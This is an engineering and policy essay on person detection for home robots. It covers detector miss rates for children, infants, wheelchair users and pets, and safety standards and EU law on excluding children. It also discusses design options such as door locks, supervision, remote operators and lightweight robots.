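Aly and ElAarag (2026), in *No Pedestrian Left Behind*, trained a newer detector, YOLOv12, on street images of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. It still missed 26% of them, but that figure includes people it detected and put in the wrong group. A robot would still stop for a child it took for an elderly person. The team then simulated a pedestrian crossing in which the detector had a 26% chance of missing the person in each video frame. If the frames were independent, the chance of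 ten misses in a row would be about one in 700,000. But a child sitting still behind a chair looks much the same in every frame, so a detector that misses her in one frame may well miss her in all ten.

The closest thing to a household test is a study of a daycare centre. *Enhancing YOLOv11n for Reliable Child Detection in Noisy Surveillance Footage* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small detector trained on indoor surveillance images. The detector missed 7.5% of the 3,755 children in 564 separate images. Pasting cut-outs of children into the training images, some overlapping other children and some cut off at the edge, reduced this to 6.3%. Running the detector on overlapping pieces of each image, a technique meant to recover small and partly visible children, left the miss rate practically unchanged.

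These results are much better than the street figures, but the training and test images came from a dataset recorded with a single camera. The detector was tested in the same room it was trained on, so the results don't show how well it would work in another room. The team also discarded the labels for adults, so the two groups can't be compared.

A robot that should move more slowly when children are present must recognise that a person is a child, as well as detect the person. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of three tools on 10,000 captioned pictures. The best tool identified 75.3% of the pictures that showed a child. The pictures include fictional depictions, so the rate for a robot's camera could be quite different. Still, "no child in the room" would be an unreliable monitored condition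 if the robot relied on this kind of recognition.

Children also run, and nobody can enforce a walking pace on a four-year-old. For a child running at an assumed 3,000 mm/s, the small arm from the factory example would need a separation of about 1,400 mm instead of 800 mm, which is more than half the width of a 2.5-metre kitchen. A stopping zone that large would halt the arm for almost anyone who comes in to fetch a glass.

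### People on the floor

An infant on the floor moves slowly, so speed is not the difficulty. The camera may not see her at all. Suppose a camera sits 1.2 metres above the floor, looks straight ahead and covers 30 degrees above and below the horizontal. The floor comes into view only at a distance of

1.2 m / tan 30° ≈ 2.1 m

and an infant lying flat, about 15 cm high, drops out of the picture entirely at about 1.8 metres. No amount of training helps with a person who isn't in the image. A camera 10 cm above the floor would see the infant well, but it would see only the lowest 68 cm of an adult standing one metre away.

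The maker has full control over the camera's viewpoint and can tilt the camera or fit another one. But a low camera produces images that are unfamiliar to the detector. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), a collection of street images taken from a pedestrian's height, argues that this viewpoint is a separate visual domain, because datasets from vehicles and drones differ in camera height, movement and the mix of objects. Images taken from ankle height differ even more from most training images.

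*Cross-Modal Analysis of Human Detection for Robotics* (Linder, Vaskevicius and colleagues, 2021) compared sensors on a mobile robot in a food warehouse. Laser scanners mounted near the floor, which measure distances in a single horizontal plane, gave the weakest results overall. Carts and brooms blocked their view, and the scanners had trouble in a scene where some people sat or knelt. Only detectors that used both colour and depth images appeared to find people reliably in any posture, including lying on the floor.

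That last finding is encouraging, but it rests on little data. The team recorded more than 55 hours but labelled only three minutes for this comparison, and it gave no separate miss rate to support its impression about postures. Designers of a home robot would need that rate, because a person who has fallen beside the robot cannot step out of its way.

A blanket makes detection harder because it also hides the person's limbs and outline. The motion detector that Fraunhofer IKS adds as a fallback in the factory would be little help here. It would often raise false alarms when the dog or the curtains moved, and it would miss someone asleep under a blanket, who hardly moves. A householder can't reasonably forbid naps, so the condition that nobody is lying under a blanket remains an assumption unless the robot has a sensor that can detect people lying still under cover.

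### Wheelchairs and costumes

A wheelchair changes a person's height and outline and hides part of the legs. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset from Polytechnique Montréal, covers nine categories of people with mobility aids and includes tests of seven detectors. Ordinary datasets label all of these people "pedestrian", so a tester can't tell whether a detector misses them more often than other people. The PMMA images come from an outdoor parking lot, so they lack the tables and door frames that can hide part of a wheelchair or its user in a home.

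The resident's wheelchair is known in advance, so the householder can declare it when setting up the robot, and the maker can include that type in its tests. A visitor, however, may bring a model of walking frame that nobody has tested.

There is some evidence that detectors can cope with unusual clothing. Linder and colleagues report that their colour-and-depth detectors had no trouble with unusual protective clothing if they had first been trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. This conflicts with Kurzidem and colleagues' concern about protective suits in the factory, though the difference may simply be due to different suits and detectors. Neither result covers a guest at a carnival party under a white sheet, with no visible arms or legs. The householder could enforce the operating domain by switching the robot off for the party, but this works only if somebody remembers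 to do it.

### Pets

None of the studies above tested pets, so the following comparison is based on reasoning rather than measurements. A crawling infant and a medium-sized dog are similar in height, move on all fours, and stop and change direction without warning. A detector can mistake the dog for a child, which causes an unnecessary stop, or the child for a dog, which may cause an injury.

The maker can have the robot stop for animals as well as people, so that mistaking a person for an animal isn't dangerous. But a cat that crosses the kitchen forty times a day would then stop the arm forty times, and the householder would soon look for a way to turn the detection off. If the robot ignores animals instead, the safety claim depends on telling them apart from people, which is the hardest distinction the robot has to make in the home. A factory arm may likewise ignore driverless trucks,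 but they don't look like a worker, even one on her hands and knees.

A tag on the dog's collar, similar to Amazon's vests, could help the robot identify the dog, but it also creates a risk. The robot may discount the tagged shape in the corner even though an infant is lying behind the dog or holding on to it. The robot can safely use the tag to confirm where the dog is, but not to conclude that nobody else is there.

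Householders can keep a dog out of the kitchen, and a closed door properly enforces this condition. Enforcement is much weaker with cats or in open-plan flats.

### Mirrors, screens and furniture

Pictures of people are rare in the factory hall, at least near the arm. In a living room, the television shows people for hours, family photographs hang on the wall, and a wardrobe mirror reflects whoever walks past. The immediate effect is false alarms. A depth sensor helps with the television and the photographs because it measures a flat surface where a real person would have volume. It helps less with the mirror because the reflected person can appear to stand behind the wall.

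Marking the screen's position and ignoring every person detected there would replace a nuisance with a hazard, because the robot would also ignore a child standing in front of the television. A safer rule would ignore a detection only if the depth reading also shows that nothing stands in front of the screen. The householder decides where mirrors and screens go. The robot could compare the room with a stored map and report a new mirror, but it would first have to recognise it as one.

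Furniture hides people and also makes it harder to measure where they are. Linder and colleagues tested a simple method that finds a person in the colour image and reads the distance from the depth values inside the bounding box. If most of those values belong to something in front of or behind the person, the distance is wrong. A kitchen chair behind someone, for example, could cause the robot to detect the person but place them too far away.

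Walls and shelves can have a stronger effect. One of the warehouse methods grouped laser points into clusters and classified each cluster as a person or not. Its average precision, a summary score that reaches 100% for a perfect detector, was 77.1% in an open area and 12.6% in a narrow storage room. The method failed when people stood close to a wall or to the robot's own handlebar, and most places in a small flat are close to a wall.

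Householders rearrange furniture without thinking of the robot. The layout is a monitored condition because a map comparison can reveal that the sofa has moved, but the comparison can't detect whether someone is behind it.

### Darkness, low sun and steam

Darkness is the easiest of these to deal with, since the maker can put a lamp and a light sensor on the robot, and both are worth having. In the street study by Li and colleagues, the average miss rate for adults was 18.80% by day and 37.72% at night. Not all of this difference is due to light, because the day and night images show different people and mostly come from different datasets. Aly and ElAarag assume adequate lighting for their crossing system.

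A thermal camera works without visible light. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) proposes using one to detect young pedestrians in difficult conditions, and criticises standard datasets for lacking age labels and often under-representing young people. In a home, dogs, ovens and radiators can also be warm, so warmth alone does not identify a person.

Low sun is harder to manage, though the householder can draw the blinds. A light sensor on top of the robot may give a normal reading while the sun shines straight into the lens and washes out half the picture. A better check counts overexposed pixels in the camera image and stops the robot when there are too many, particularly in the area it is about to enter.

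Steam comes and goes within minutes and may cover only the part of the room where someone is standing at the stove. It can also leave condensation on the lens after the air has cleared. The maker can add a check for loss of contrast, but a plain white wall also has little contrast, so the check will sometimes stop the robot when there is no steam. An extractor hood reduces the steam if somebody switches it on.

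### Variation within a home and between homes

Homes vary in two ways, which people often combine when they call homes "more variable" than factories. A single home changes a great deal over a day and a year, and homes also differ from one another. A maker can address the first kind of variation by testing longer in the same home, but can address the second only by testing in more homes.

The warehouse results show that variation within a building and differences between places both matter. The methods ranked differently in two scenes from the same warehouse. The lidar detectors had been trained on street scenes, and one improved when the team retrained it on data from the warehouse. Differences between places also mattered in the two factory cells that Bajrami and colleagues observed.

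The miss rate in a particular home, p_i, can be written as

p_i = μ + b_i

where μ is the average over all homes and b_i is the amount by which this home differs from that average. More hours in one home give a better estimate of its own p_i. More homes give a better estimate of μ and of how widely b_i varies. Neither supplies the value of b_i for the next customer.

Suppose a maker tests fifty homes and finds an average miss rate of 2%. Every home might be close to 2%, or forty-nine might be at 1% and one at 51%, perhaps because the family keeps the lights low and wears dark clothes in front of dark cupboards. The average is the same either way, so the maker should also publish the spread and the miss rate of the worst home.

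If the maker picks fifty homes at random and finds a serious problem in none of them, the true share of homes with such a problem could still be as high as 5.8%, or about one in seventeen, at the usual 95% confidence level. Another thousand hours in the same fifty homes would not lower that figure. Trial homes are also rarely a random sample, because they belong to volunteers, often near the maker's offices. The *ROD-Dataset* paper criticises earlier pedestrian datasets for a similar reason. Each came from a single region, so a model trained on it had examples only of how objects look there.

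### What a robot can learn about one household

In some ways, a home could make person detection easier. A household has perhaps four regular members, one layout and a few habits, while a factory hall may have hundreds of workers over a year. A robot that works in the same home for months could learn what each family member looks like on the floor, in a dressing gown or behind the kitchen table.

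The warehouse study offers some support for this. Linder and colleagues used their camera-based detector to label about 27,000 warehouse frames automatically, then trained a lidar detector on them. In the busier scene, the lidar detector's average precision was 94.4%, compared with 82.9% for the same type of detector trained on hand-labelled street data. A home robot with both sensors could train its own lidar detector this way in its first weeks. The daycare result also suggests that a detector can do fairly well in a room if it was trained on data from that room.

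The gain from training is greatest for the people who are there most. For example, if residents account for 95% of approaches to the robot and visitors for 5%, a trained detector that misses 1% of residents and 20% of visitors has an overall miss rate of just under 2%. That looks good, but visitors would account for about half of all misses, and they know the least about the robot.

The household also changes. A baby who lay in a cot when the robot arrived may be crawling six months later, and the robot will have no pictures of her crawling until she starts. If the detector retrains itself, the maker's test results do not automatically apply to the new version. One compromise is to leave the detector unchanged and let the robot learn only the layout, such as the positions of mirrors and doors. This would help the robot handle unfamiliar surroundings and avoid much of the trouble of learning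 from the people who live there.

### The household conditions sorted

The table applies the factory's labels to a home robot and lists who could control each condition. A label with "if" depends on equipment or a habit that a particular home may not have.

| Condition | Who or what could hold or check it | Label | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people the maker planned for are near the robot | Householder: front door, lockable kitchen door | Assumed; enforced if a locked door stops the arm when it opens | Visitors, open-plan rooms, children who live there |
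| Nobody approaches faster than the speed used for the stopping distance | Nobody; the robot could measure speed | Assumed; monitored if it does | A running child, a fall |
| The cameras cover the floor beside the robot | Maker: camera height and tilt, an extra low camera | Enforced if the maker fits them | A bag or chair in front of the lens |
| Nobody lies under a blanket within reach | Nobody | Assumed | A nap, illness |
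| Wheelchairs and walking frames resemble those tested | Householder declares them; maker tests them | Assumed | A visitor's different model |
| Clothing leaves a human outline visible | Householder: switches the robot off for parties | Assumed; enforced, weakly, if somebody remembers | A costume, a towel over the head |
| No pet is in the room | Householder: closed door | Enforced, weakly | A cat, a door left ajar |
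| Mirrors, screens and posters are where they were at set-up | Householder; the robot could compare the room with a map | Assumed; monitored if it does | A new television, a mirrored wardrobe door left open |
| Furniture does not hide people | Householder; a map reveals moved furniture but not who is behind it | Assumed | A moved sofa, a blanket den |
| The room is bright enough | Maker: lamp and light sensor on the robot | Enforced if it has a lamp; monitored if it has a sensor | A failed lamp, deep shadow |
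| Low sun does not blind the camera | Householder: blinds; maker: check for overexposed pixels | Assumed; monitored if the maker adds the check | Open blinds on a winter afternoon |
| Steam and condensation do not blur the picture | Householder: extractor hood; maker: contrast check | Assumed; monitored, weakly, if the maker adds the check | A boiling pan, a fogged lens |

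## Which people and uses a manufacturer may exclude

A manufacturer could shorten the household table most easily by writing "not for use near children" in the manual. That would remove the running child, the infant on the floor and the blanket den. The detector would then have to find only adults, whom it misses less often, and the manufacturer could justify claiming a much lower miss rate.

A manufacturer may exclude children from the detector's operating domain if the detector cannot find them reliably. But children would still be in the kitchen, where the robot can hurt them, so something else has to protect them. A manufacturer that sells a robot on the basis of its operating domain also makes a claim about whose safety it is responsible for, and both engineering standards and European law limit that claim.

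### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk assessment, requires designers to begin with the limits of the machine, including how people will use it. The assessment must cover both intended use, which follows the maker's instructions, and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the maker did not intend but can expect from ordinary human behaviour. The 2010 edition lists the behaviour of children as a source of such misuse, along with carelessness, taking the easiest way through a task and pressure to keep a machine running. In factories, the last three are familiar from taped-down gate switches.

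A child can be in danger without using the robot. ISO 12100 therefore also requires the designer to consider other people who may foreseeably be exposed, such as operators of neighbouring machines, visitors and members of the public, including children. The infant under the table belongs in this group. She isn't misusing anything, and the manufacturer can't exclude her from the assessment, however it defines the intended user.

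"Not for use near children" fails as an exclusion because the maker can predict, without any research, that children will be near the robot. Parents who buy a robot to cook or tidy will run it while the family is at home, because that is when the cooking and tidying need doing. A couple without children may have a nephew to stay.

A manufacturer has to plan for foreseeable behaviour, such as a child hanging from the gripper or an adult putting a kitchen knife in it, but probably not for a householder who bolts the arm to a car roof and drives it around. For cases in between, the manufacturer needs evidence, such as trials in homes and complaints about earlier models, and has to update its assessment when customers do something unexpected.

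Chainsaw manuals tell users to keep children away, which is widely accepted, but the same instruction is harder to justify for a home robot. The person holding a chainsaw can see who is near and let go of the trigger, and the saw can't work without its dangerous cutting edge. A home robot may run unattended for hours in the rooms where a child lives, and its maker can often make it slower or lighter and still have a useful product.

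### Design first, safeguards second, warnings last

ISO 12100 also sets the order in which a designer must reduce risk:

1. Inherently safe design removes the hazard or makes it smaller, for example with a lighter arm, lower speed or fewer places where a finger can get trapped.
2. Safeguards protect people from what remains. A fence is one, and so is a person detector that stops the arm.
3. Information for use warns people about the risk that is still left.

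A designer may not use a warning in place of a design measure or safeguard that was reasonably available. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the new edition of ISO 13482, covers design measures first, then safeguards, then warnings in its clauses on autonomous decisions, environmental conditions and navigation. Each clause then covers verification and validation.

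The order matters because design measures work even when the detector fails. For example, halving an arm's speed from 500 to 250 mm/s cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. Slowing the arm does much less to reduce the separation needed between the arm and a person. For a child running at 3,000 mm/s, that distance falls only from about 1,400 to 1,340 mm if the stopping time stays the same, since most of it comes from the child's own speed.

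A person detector is a safeguard, so excluding children from its domain leaves a gap at the second step. If the manufacturer fills that gap only with a sentence in the manual, children are protected only at the third step. That protection depends on the manual's reader, who may be a parent cooking with her back to the room. An infant can't read the manual, and a visiting plumber will never see it. "No children nearby" therefore remains an assumed condition.

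The same exclusion can be acceptable if there is an adequate measure behind it. The table compares some versions a maker might try.

| What the maker writes | What protects a child | Does the exclusion hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| "Not for use near children" | A warning | No |
| "Not for sale to households with children" | A question at purchase | No; children visit and families grow |
| "The arm runs only with the kitchen door locked" | A door switch that stops the arm, and a check that the room is empty before it starts | Yes, in a kitchen with such a door |
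| "The detector is not validated for children" | An arm too slow and light to injure a child | Yes, if the maker has tested contact using limits suitable for children |
| "Do not let children ride on the robot" | A load sensor that stops it, plus the warning | Possibly; it depends on how light a child the sensor can detect |

A robot that works only behind a locked door must still check that the room is empty, because the door could lock a child in with it, as a factory gate can shut in a worker. Requiring a locked door also means the robot can work in fewer homes. This restriction is fair to buyers, since someone with an open-plan kitchen knows before paying that the robot is unsuitable.

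### Where the robot standards draw the line

The ISO committee for robotics distinguishes industrial robots from others by who can reach them. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) covers robots that need active control to stay upright, including humanoids. It applies only in industrial environments, which the drafts define as places that exclude the public or restrict its access. It refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, for robots used elsewhere.

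Whether a setting counts as industrial depends on the building, not the machine. A humanoid moved from a warehouse to a flat therefore needs a different standard, and the safety case built for the warehouse no longer applies. Restricting access is enough to make a site industrial, so a factory that admits supervised school groups could still qualify, and children may come near the machine there.

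Carole Franklin, director of standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea in early 2026 that humanoids sit on the boundary between the industrial and service standards. The committee is setting the new standard's scope to avoid overlap with ISO 13482. This is sensible, but it could leave a gap if the home standard covers balance less thoroughly than the factory one. Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (2025) that existing standards overlook both dynamic stability and interaction with untrained users. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 does at least address dynamic stability, with clauses on instability during travel and in a collision.

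ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is to contain requirements common to industrial and service robots. It uses the same definition of an industrial environment and adds that service robotics "can be used with any age or ability". That wording makes it hard to justify restricting a home robot to healthy adults. But the document excludes service robots that ISO 13482 already covers, so the wording has limited direct effect. It shows how the committee understands service robots but doesn't specify a test that a home robot must pass.

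IEC 60335 is the family of standards for household appliances, and a new member will cover robots used indoors. DIN's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), the German version of the draft known as IEC 63682, covers reasonably foreseeable hazards "encountered by all persons". That phrase may still allow exceptions, including for some children. The 2010 edition of the parent standard, IEC 60335-1, uses it too, but generally does not take into account children playing with the appliance, or people who cannot use it safely without supervision or instruction. If the robot standard keeps those exceptions, manufacturers will probably cite them, but they would have difficulty applying them to a child walking past, who is neither using the robot nor playing with it.

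The appliance standard may not apply to every home robot either. The original proposal, BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, was meant for existing hand-operated appliances that are gaining some autonomy, and it excluded robots under ISO 13482. A food mixer that moves along the worktop would fit the proposal, while a general-purpose arm that cooks and fetches parcels fits ISO 13482 better. A maker should work out early which standard applies, because the two could require different tests.

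ISO 13482 is the most useful standard for writing a domestic operating domain. The 2024 draft covers stationary, mobile and wearable service robots, but not robot toys or cleaning robots that have their own standards. It refers to ISO 13855 for approach speeds and ISO 15534 for body dimensions. A footnote requires anyone using those figures to consider whether they suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

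Under the footnote, a manufacturer that uses 1,600 mm/s for a home because a factory did has to justify the choice. A running child may move faster than that. An older person with a walking frame moves more slowly, but may need longer to get out of the way, and her hand or head may be at a different height from the one assumed. The phrase "intended users" is a weak point because a manufacturer could argue that a child is only a bystander, so it should also state which figures it used for bystanders.

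The draft also includes examples of operational spaces (Annex B) and of a safeguarded space (Annex E). A safeguarded space in a home could work like a small factory cell, such as a corner the robot may use only while no people are in it. Both annexes are informative, meaning that they impose no requirements. Annex C, which is binding, sets the requirements for the performance of safety functions.

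None of these four documents was a finished standard at its latest listing.

| Document | Covers | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for personal and professional use | ISO registered the final draft in July 2025 and had not published it by mid-June 2026; it will replace the 2014 edition |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing robots in industrial environments | Committee draft in June 2026; publication planned for about May 2028 |
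| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | ISO listed a second working draft in April 2026 |
| IEC 63682 | Indoor robots for household and similar use | Draft for vote; DIN accepted objections until 15 July 2026 |

The footnote and annexes of ISO 13482 come from the public preview of the 2024 draft, and the final draft may differ. The wording on age and on "all persons" comes from published scopes and abstracts, which are useful for planning but not detailed enough to certify a product against. A maker who launches before the new ISO 13482 appears can use the 2014 edition, but will probably have to repeat parts of the assessment.

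### What European law requires

Standards are voluntary in principle, but product law binds every manufacturer that sells in the European Union. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Some guides still give the original text's date of 14 January, which the compliance firm IBF Solutions lists as corrected. There is no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) by the law firm Gowling WLG.

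The Regulation follows the same order of risk reduction as ISO 12100 and also requires makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. It protects every "exposed person", which means anyone wholly or partly inside a danger zone. A child within reach of the arm is therefore an exposed person even if the manual describes the user as an adult. According to Gowling WLG, foreseeable misuse will explicitly include malicious acts by third parties, so a maker must consider someone tampering with the detector over the home's wireless network.

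Gowling WLG explains that an independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The firm reads this as covering any machinery that uses machine learning for a safety function. That reading may be too broad, because a detector trained once and then left unchanged does not evolve after delivery. A maker who wants to avoid the assessment for that reason should settle the question before launch. The requirement is much clearer for a detector that keeps learning in the home, and its maker must also keep the machine within defined safety limits however its behaviour changes.

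In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to move machinery out of its main high-risk regime. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of the technology affected, and notes that the general safety requirements for machines still apply in full in the meantime.

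Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises moving machinery out of the AI Act because this temporarily leaves machine makers without binding rules specific to AI. Its example is a forklift whose detector misses a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, with no record to show why. The gap would exist even without the move, because the same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028. The move does add the risk that the Commission will deliver the new requirements late or weaken them.

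The amendment also stops a maker from keeping a person detector out of the safety rules just by describing it as a convenience feature. The amended AI Act defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. If the arm depends on the detector to avoid hitting people, the detector's failure endangers them, so it meets the definition whatever purpose the maker states.

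It is not always clear whether the Machinery Regulation covers a particular home robot. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU directives on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, and almost any robot with Wi-Fi counts as radio equipment. A kitchen arm sold only for cooking could therefore be excluded. A humanoid that fetches, carries and talks is less clearly a household appliance. The draft of ISO 13482 contains an annex linking the standard to the Machinery Regulation, which suggests that its committee expects the Regulation to cover at least some service robots.

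The classification affects who assesses the detector and which AI requirements apply. It makes little difference to whether a manufacturer may exclude children, because makers of radio equipment must also assess safety under reasonably foreseeable conditions, which for a robot in a family kitchen include having a child beside it.

The General Product Safety Regulation, (EU) 2023/988, has applied to consumer products since 13 December 2024. For products with their own EU safety rules, it covers the risks those rules leave out. It requires makers to consider the people who will use a product, particularly vulnerable consumers such as children, older people and people with disabilities. They must also consider whether a product not meant for children is likely to appeal to them because of its appearance. A maker that gives a humanoid large round eyes and a cheerful voice may make it attractive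 to children, even if the manual excludes them.

### An employer's power to instruct

Factories also rely on exclusions, many of them legitimate. The domain of the Fraunhofer hall can leave out children because the employer controls who enters. The EU's framework directive on safety at work, 89/391/EEC, supports this by requiring employers to train workers and to let only those with adequate instructions enter areas of serious and specific danger. The directive also requires workers to follow their training and instructions as far as they can.

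American standards assign similar responsibilities. ANSI/A3 R15.08-3 sets out what companies using industrial mobile robots must do to run them safely from day to day (Automation World, *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series*, 2026). A robot maker can therefore write "trained staff only" and expect the company using the robot to have the authority and the duty to enforce it.

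An employer still can't rely on instructions alone. The framework directive lists avoiding risks first and instructing workers last among its principles of prevention, and ISO 12100 sets a similar order for designers. Workers' duties also do not relieve the employer of responsibility. Social Europe similarly calls for those who design, make and deploy AI in machines to be accountable for it. This matters because DGUV has found managers who know that guards have been defeated.

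Householders have no comparable duty to train guests, and nobody inspects their homes. Parents must look after their children, but that duty doesn't extend to supervising the machine, and they can't make a three-year-old follow a safety briefing. The maker can require an adult to complete a tutorial before the robot will start, which would at least show that one person saw the instructions once.

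Paid work in the home falls between factory work and private home life. An agency that sends a carer to an older person's flat has an employer's duty to instruct her, but it doesn't choose the robot or control the room. A nanny hired directly by the family may have less protection, because the framework directive excludes domestic servants from its definition of a worker. The robot's manufacturer can foresee that carers and nannies will be present and can't assume that anyone has trained them.

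## Narrowing the domain of a home robot

A manufacturer can restrict which rooms a home robot enters, when it runs, what it does and who watches it, since a sentence in the manual won't keep children and nannies away. Each restriction removes part of what the buyer is paying for. A manufacturer can also stay out of homes altogether. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) exclude using its robot Spot in homes or near children.

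1X, a robot maker in Palo Alto, chose homes rather than factories. Its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict its humanoid, NEO, to "personal, domestic use" and don't mention children, pets or supervision. Buyers must later accept separate terms of sale, which may add restrictions. NEO was still on pre-order in autumn 2026, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

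### Rooms and doors

An owner can mark rooms on a map as forbidden to the robot. NEO's owner can do this for a bedroom or bathroom, according to smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, but then the robot never cleans those rooms. The feature is meant to protect privacy. As a safety measure it does less than a factory fence, because it keeps the robot out of the nursery but doesn't stop an infant from crawling into the kitchen, where the robot is allowed.

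A closed door keeps a robot away from people unless the robot can open it. *NEO Home Robot*, 1X's launch announcement (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), lists "opening doors for guests" among the things NEO does from the first day. A robot that can do this can open a door meant to enforce a limit on its domain, and it can let in visitors the domain excludes. The designer therefore has to bar it from opening any door that protects somebody.

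A map also works only while the robot can determine its position. An amendment to the European standard for robot lawnmowers, published by the Slovenian standards institute SIST (2021), includes a rule for when a mower can't. In automatic mode, a mower may cross the boundary of its working area by no more than its own length. If it loses a signal it needs to recognise the area, it may move at most one metre further, and the blade must stop within five seconds. A home robot could follow the same rule with tighter limits, since moving another metre could take it off the top of the stairs.

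### An empty home

If the robot runs only when everyone is out, its domain contains no people, so the maker doesn't have to describe them. 1X already advertises something close to this, saying that owners can schedule chores and come back to a tidier home. A maker could enforce the restriction by linking the robot to the burglar alarm, so that the robot starts only when the alarm is set and stops when an outside door opens.

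The front door then works like the switch on a factory gate, and it gives an earlier warning than a camera on the robot would. A child running in at 3,000 mm/s from a door five metres away would take 1.7 seconds to reach the robot, while the small factory arm reacts and stops in 0.43 seconds.

The weak point of limiting a robot to an empty home is that somebody may still be inside. An alarm that checks whether the family's phones are out of the house will overlook a toddler, who has no phone, and its motion sensors may overlook a teenager asleep after a night shift. Pets also stay behind. ISO (2014), the current edition of the service robot standard, includes domestic animals in its scope "where appropriate", so a domain for an empty home still needs an entry for pets.

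Running a home robot only when nobody is home restricts some households much more than others. A couple who both work outside the home may hardly be affected, while a retired couple may rarely leave their flat empty.

### An adult in charge

Supervision lets the robot run while people are at home. It works best against hazards that develop slowly, such as a child settling down to play where the robot will soon pass. It is too slow for a sudden approach. If a parent needs one second to notice a running child and press the stop button, the child covers three metres in that time, which is more than the width of many kitchens.

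Supervision also takes up the time the robot is meant to save. Jang and colleagues describe NEO doing chores while its owner relaxes or works nearby, but someone on a video call in the next room isn't supervising the robot. A maker who relies on supervision should require a sign of it, such as a button the adult must hold down. Few people would hold a button through an hour of tidying, though they might for the two minutes it takes the robot to carry a mattress past the children.

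X Square Robot has found a more practical way to narrow the domain. The Gadgeteer (2026) mentions reports that the company's robots work in Chinese homes alongside human cleaners. A family lacks the control that a factory has, but a cleaner's employer can provide some of it by training her and telling her to keep children away.

### A short list of tasks

Of these restrictions, only leaving out dangerous tasks can remove a hazard at its source. NEO's chief executive said in an interview that the robot can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Smartmania.cz reports that cooking is blocked entirely at first.

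Limiting a home robot to a list of tasks does not remove every hazard, however. Smartmania.cz describes a 1X demonstration video in which NEO takes a mug from a person and carries it to the kitchen. The mug may be full of hot tea. A ban on handling hot things works only if the robot can recognise them, and a temperature sensor in its hand would be better evidence that it can than a camera would.

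Weave Robotics narrowed the domain much further with Isaac 0, which only folds laundry. New Atlas reports that it sits on a fixed base and needs a space of 6 by 5 feet (1.8 by 1.5 metres). An area that small could be surrounded by a light curtain, like a machine in a factory, and the robot would then need no learned person detector for safety.

A home robot's task list tends to grow. Jang and colleagues promise that NEO will gain abilities with every software update, and Sacra, a research firm, describes weekly model updates for Weave's robot. An update that adds "carry drinks" changes the operating domain even if the room stays the same, so the maker has to reassess the domain before releasing the update.

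### Installers, fixed sensors and tags

A technician who visits before the first run can measure the light, find the mirrors, fit a stair gate and check that the robot's cameras cover the floor. She can also refuse a home that doesn't suit the robot, which a manual can't do. The visit takes perhaps half a day of skilled work, and its results start to go out of date when the family buys new furniture. The technician would have to repeat it after a move or a birth, and the maker would depend on the household to report either.

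Sensors installed in the home can keep monitoring it after an inspection ends. A ceiling sensor can cover the area behind a sofa that blocks the robot's view, and a contact sensor can report all day whether a door is open. These sensors cover only the rooms where someone has installed them, and a camera in every room is a lot to ask of a household in return for help with chores such as folding towels.

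Parents could also put a tag on a toddler's clothing so that the robot slows down when it detects the signal. Like Amazon's vests, the tag protects only someone wearing it. It may be left on clothes in the laundry, and visiting children won't have one.

### A remote operator

Tau Robotics cleans homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour, using robots controlled by trained people. According to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, one operator drives each robot and watches its live camera feed throughout the visit, while AI helps with balance and motor control. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* adds that visits last no more than an hour and customers need an invitation. Gatsby, a competitor, charges $150 a visit and uses no live operator.

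NEO relies less on human operators. It works on its own by default, and a 1X employee takes over for chores it hasn't learned. The owner schedules each session and approves the operator's access by voice or phone, and lights on the robot's head change colour while the operator is connected. Owners can also use a VR headset to operate NEO from anywhere, which puts an untrained person in control of a robot that may be near children.

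An operator can recognise a person in a ghost costume, or guess that the lump under a blanket is a grandfather. Many detectors miss both. But she sees only what the robot's cameras show her, and only after a delay. If the connection adds 0.3 seconds and she takes a second to react, a running child covers 3.9 metres before the robot begins to stop. The robot therefore still has to stop for sudden approaches on its own.

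1X also promises to blur people in the picture for privacy. The operator can presumably still see that someone is there, but will probably find it harder to tell whether that person is about to step forward. The blurring also needs software that finds people, so it isn't an independent check if the robot uses the same detector for safety.

The main drawbacks are the labour required and the loss of privacy. The Gadgeteer points out that Tau pays for an hour of an operator's time on every visit, and that footage of customers' homes is used to train AI. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the lawyer Kathleen McGee, who lists images of children among the data that companies like 1X collect.

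### Contact that does no harm

All these restrictions are meant to keep people away from a moving robot or help it detect them. A designer can instead make missed detections matter much less by building a robot so light, slow and soft that it doesn't injure anyone it hits.

A robot vacuum does not need to distinguish people from furniture, because it hits both with little energy. One that weighs 4 kg and moves at 0.3 metres per second carries 0.18 joules of kinetic energy, whether it bumps into a chair leg or an ankle. *Safety Information*, the manual of one such vacuum, still tells owners to keep children and pets at a safe distance, but the protection comes from the machine's low weight and speed.

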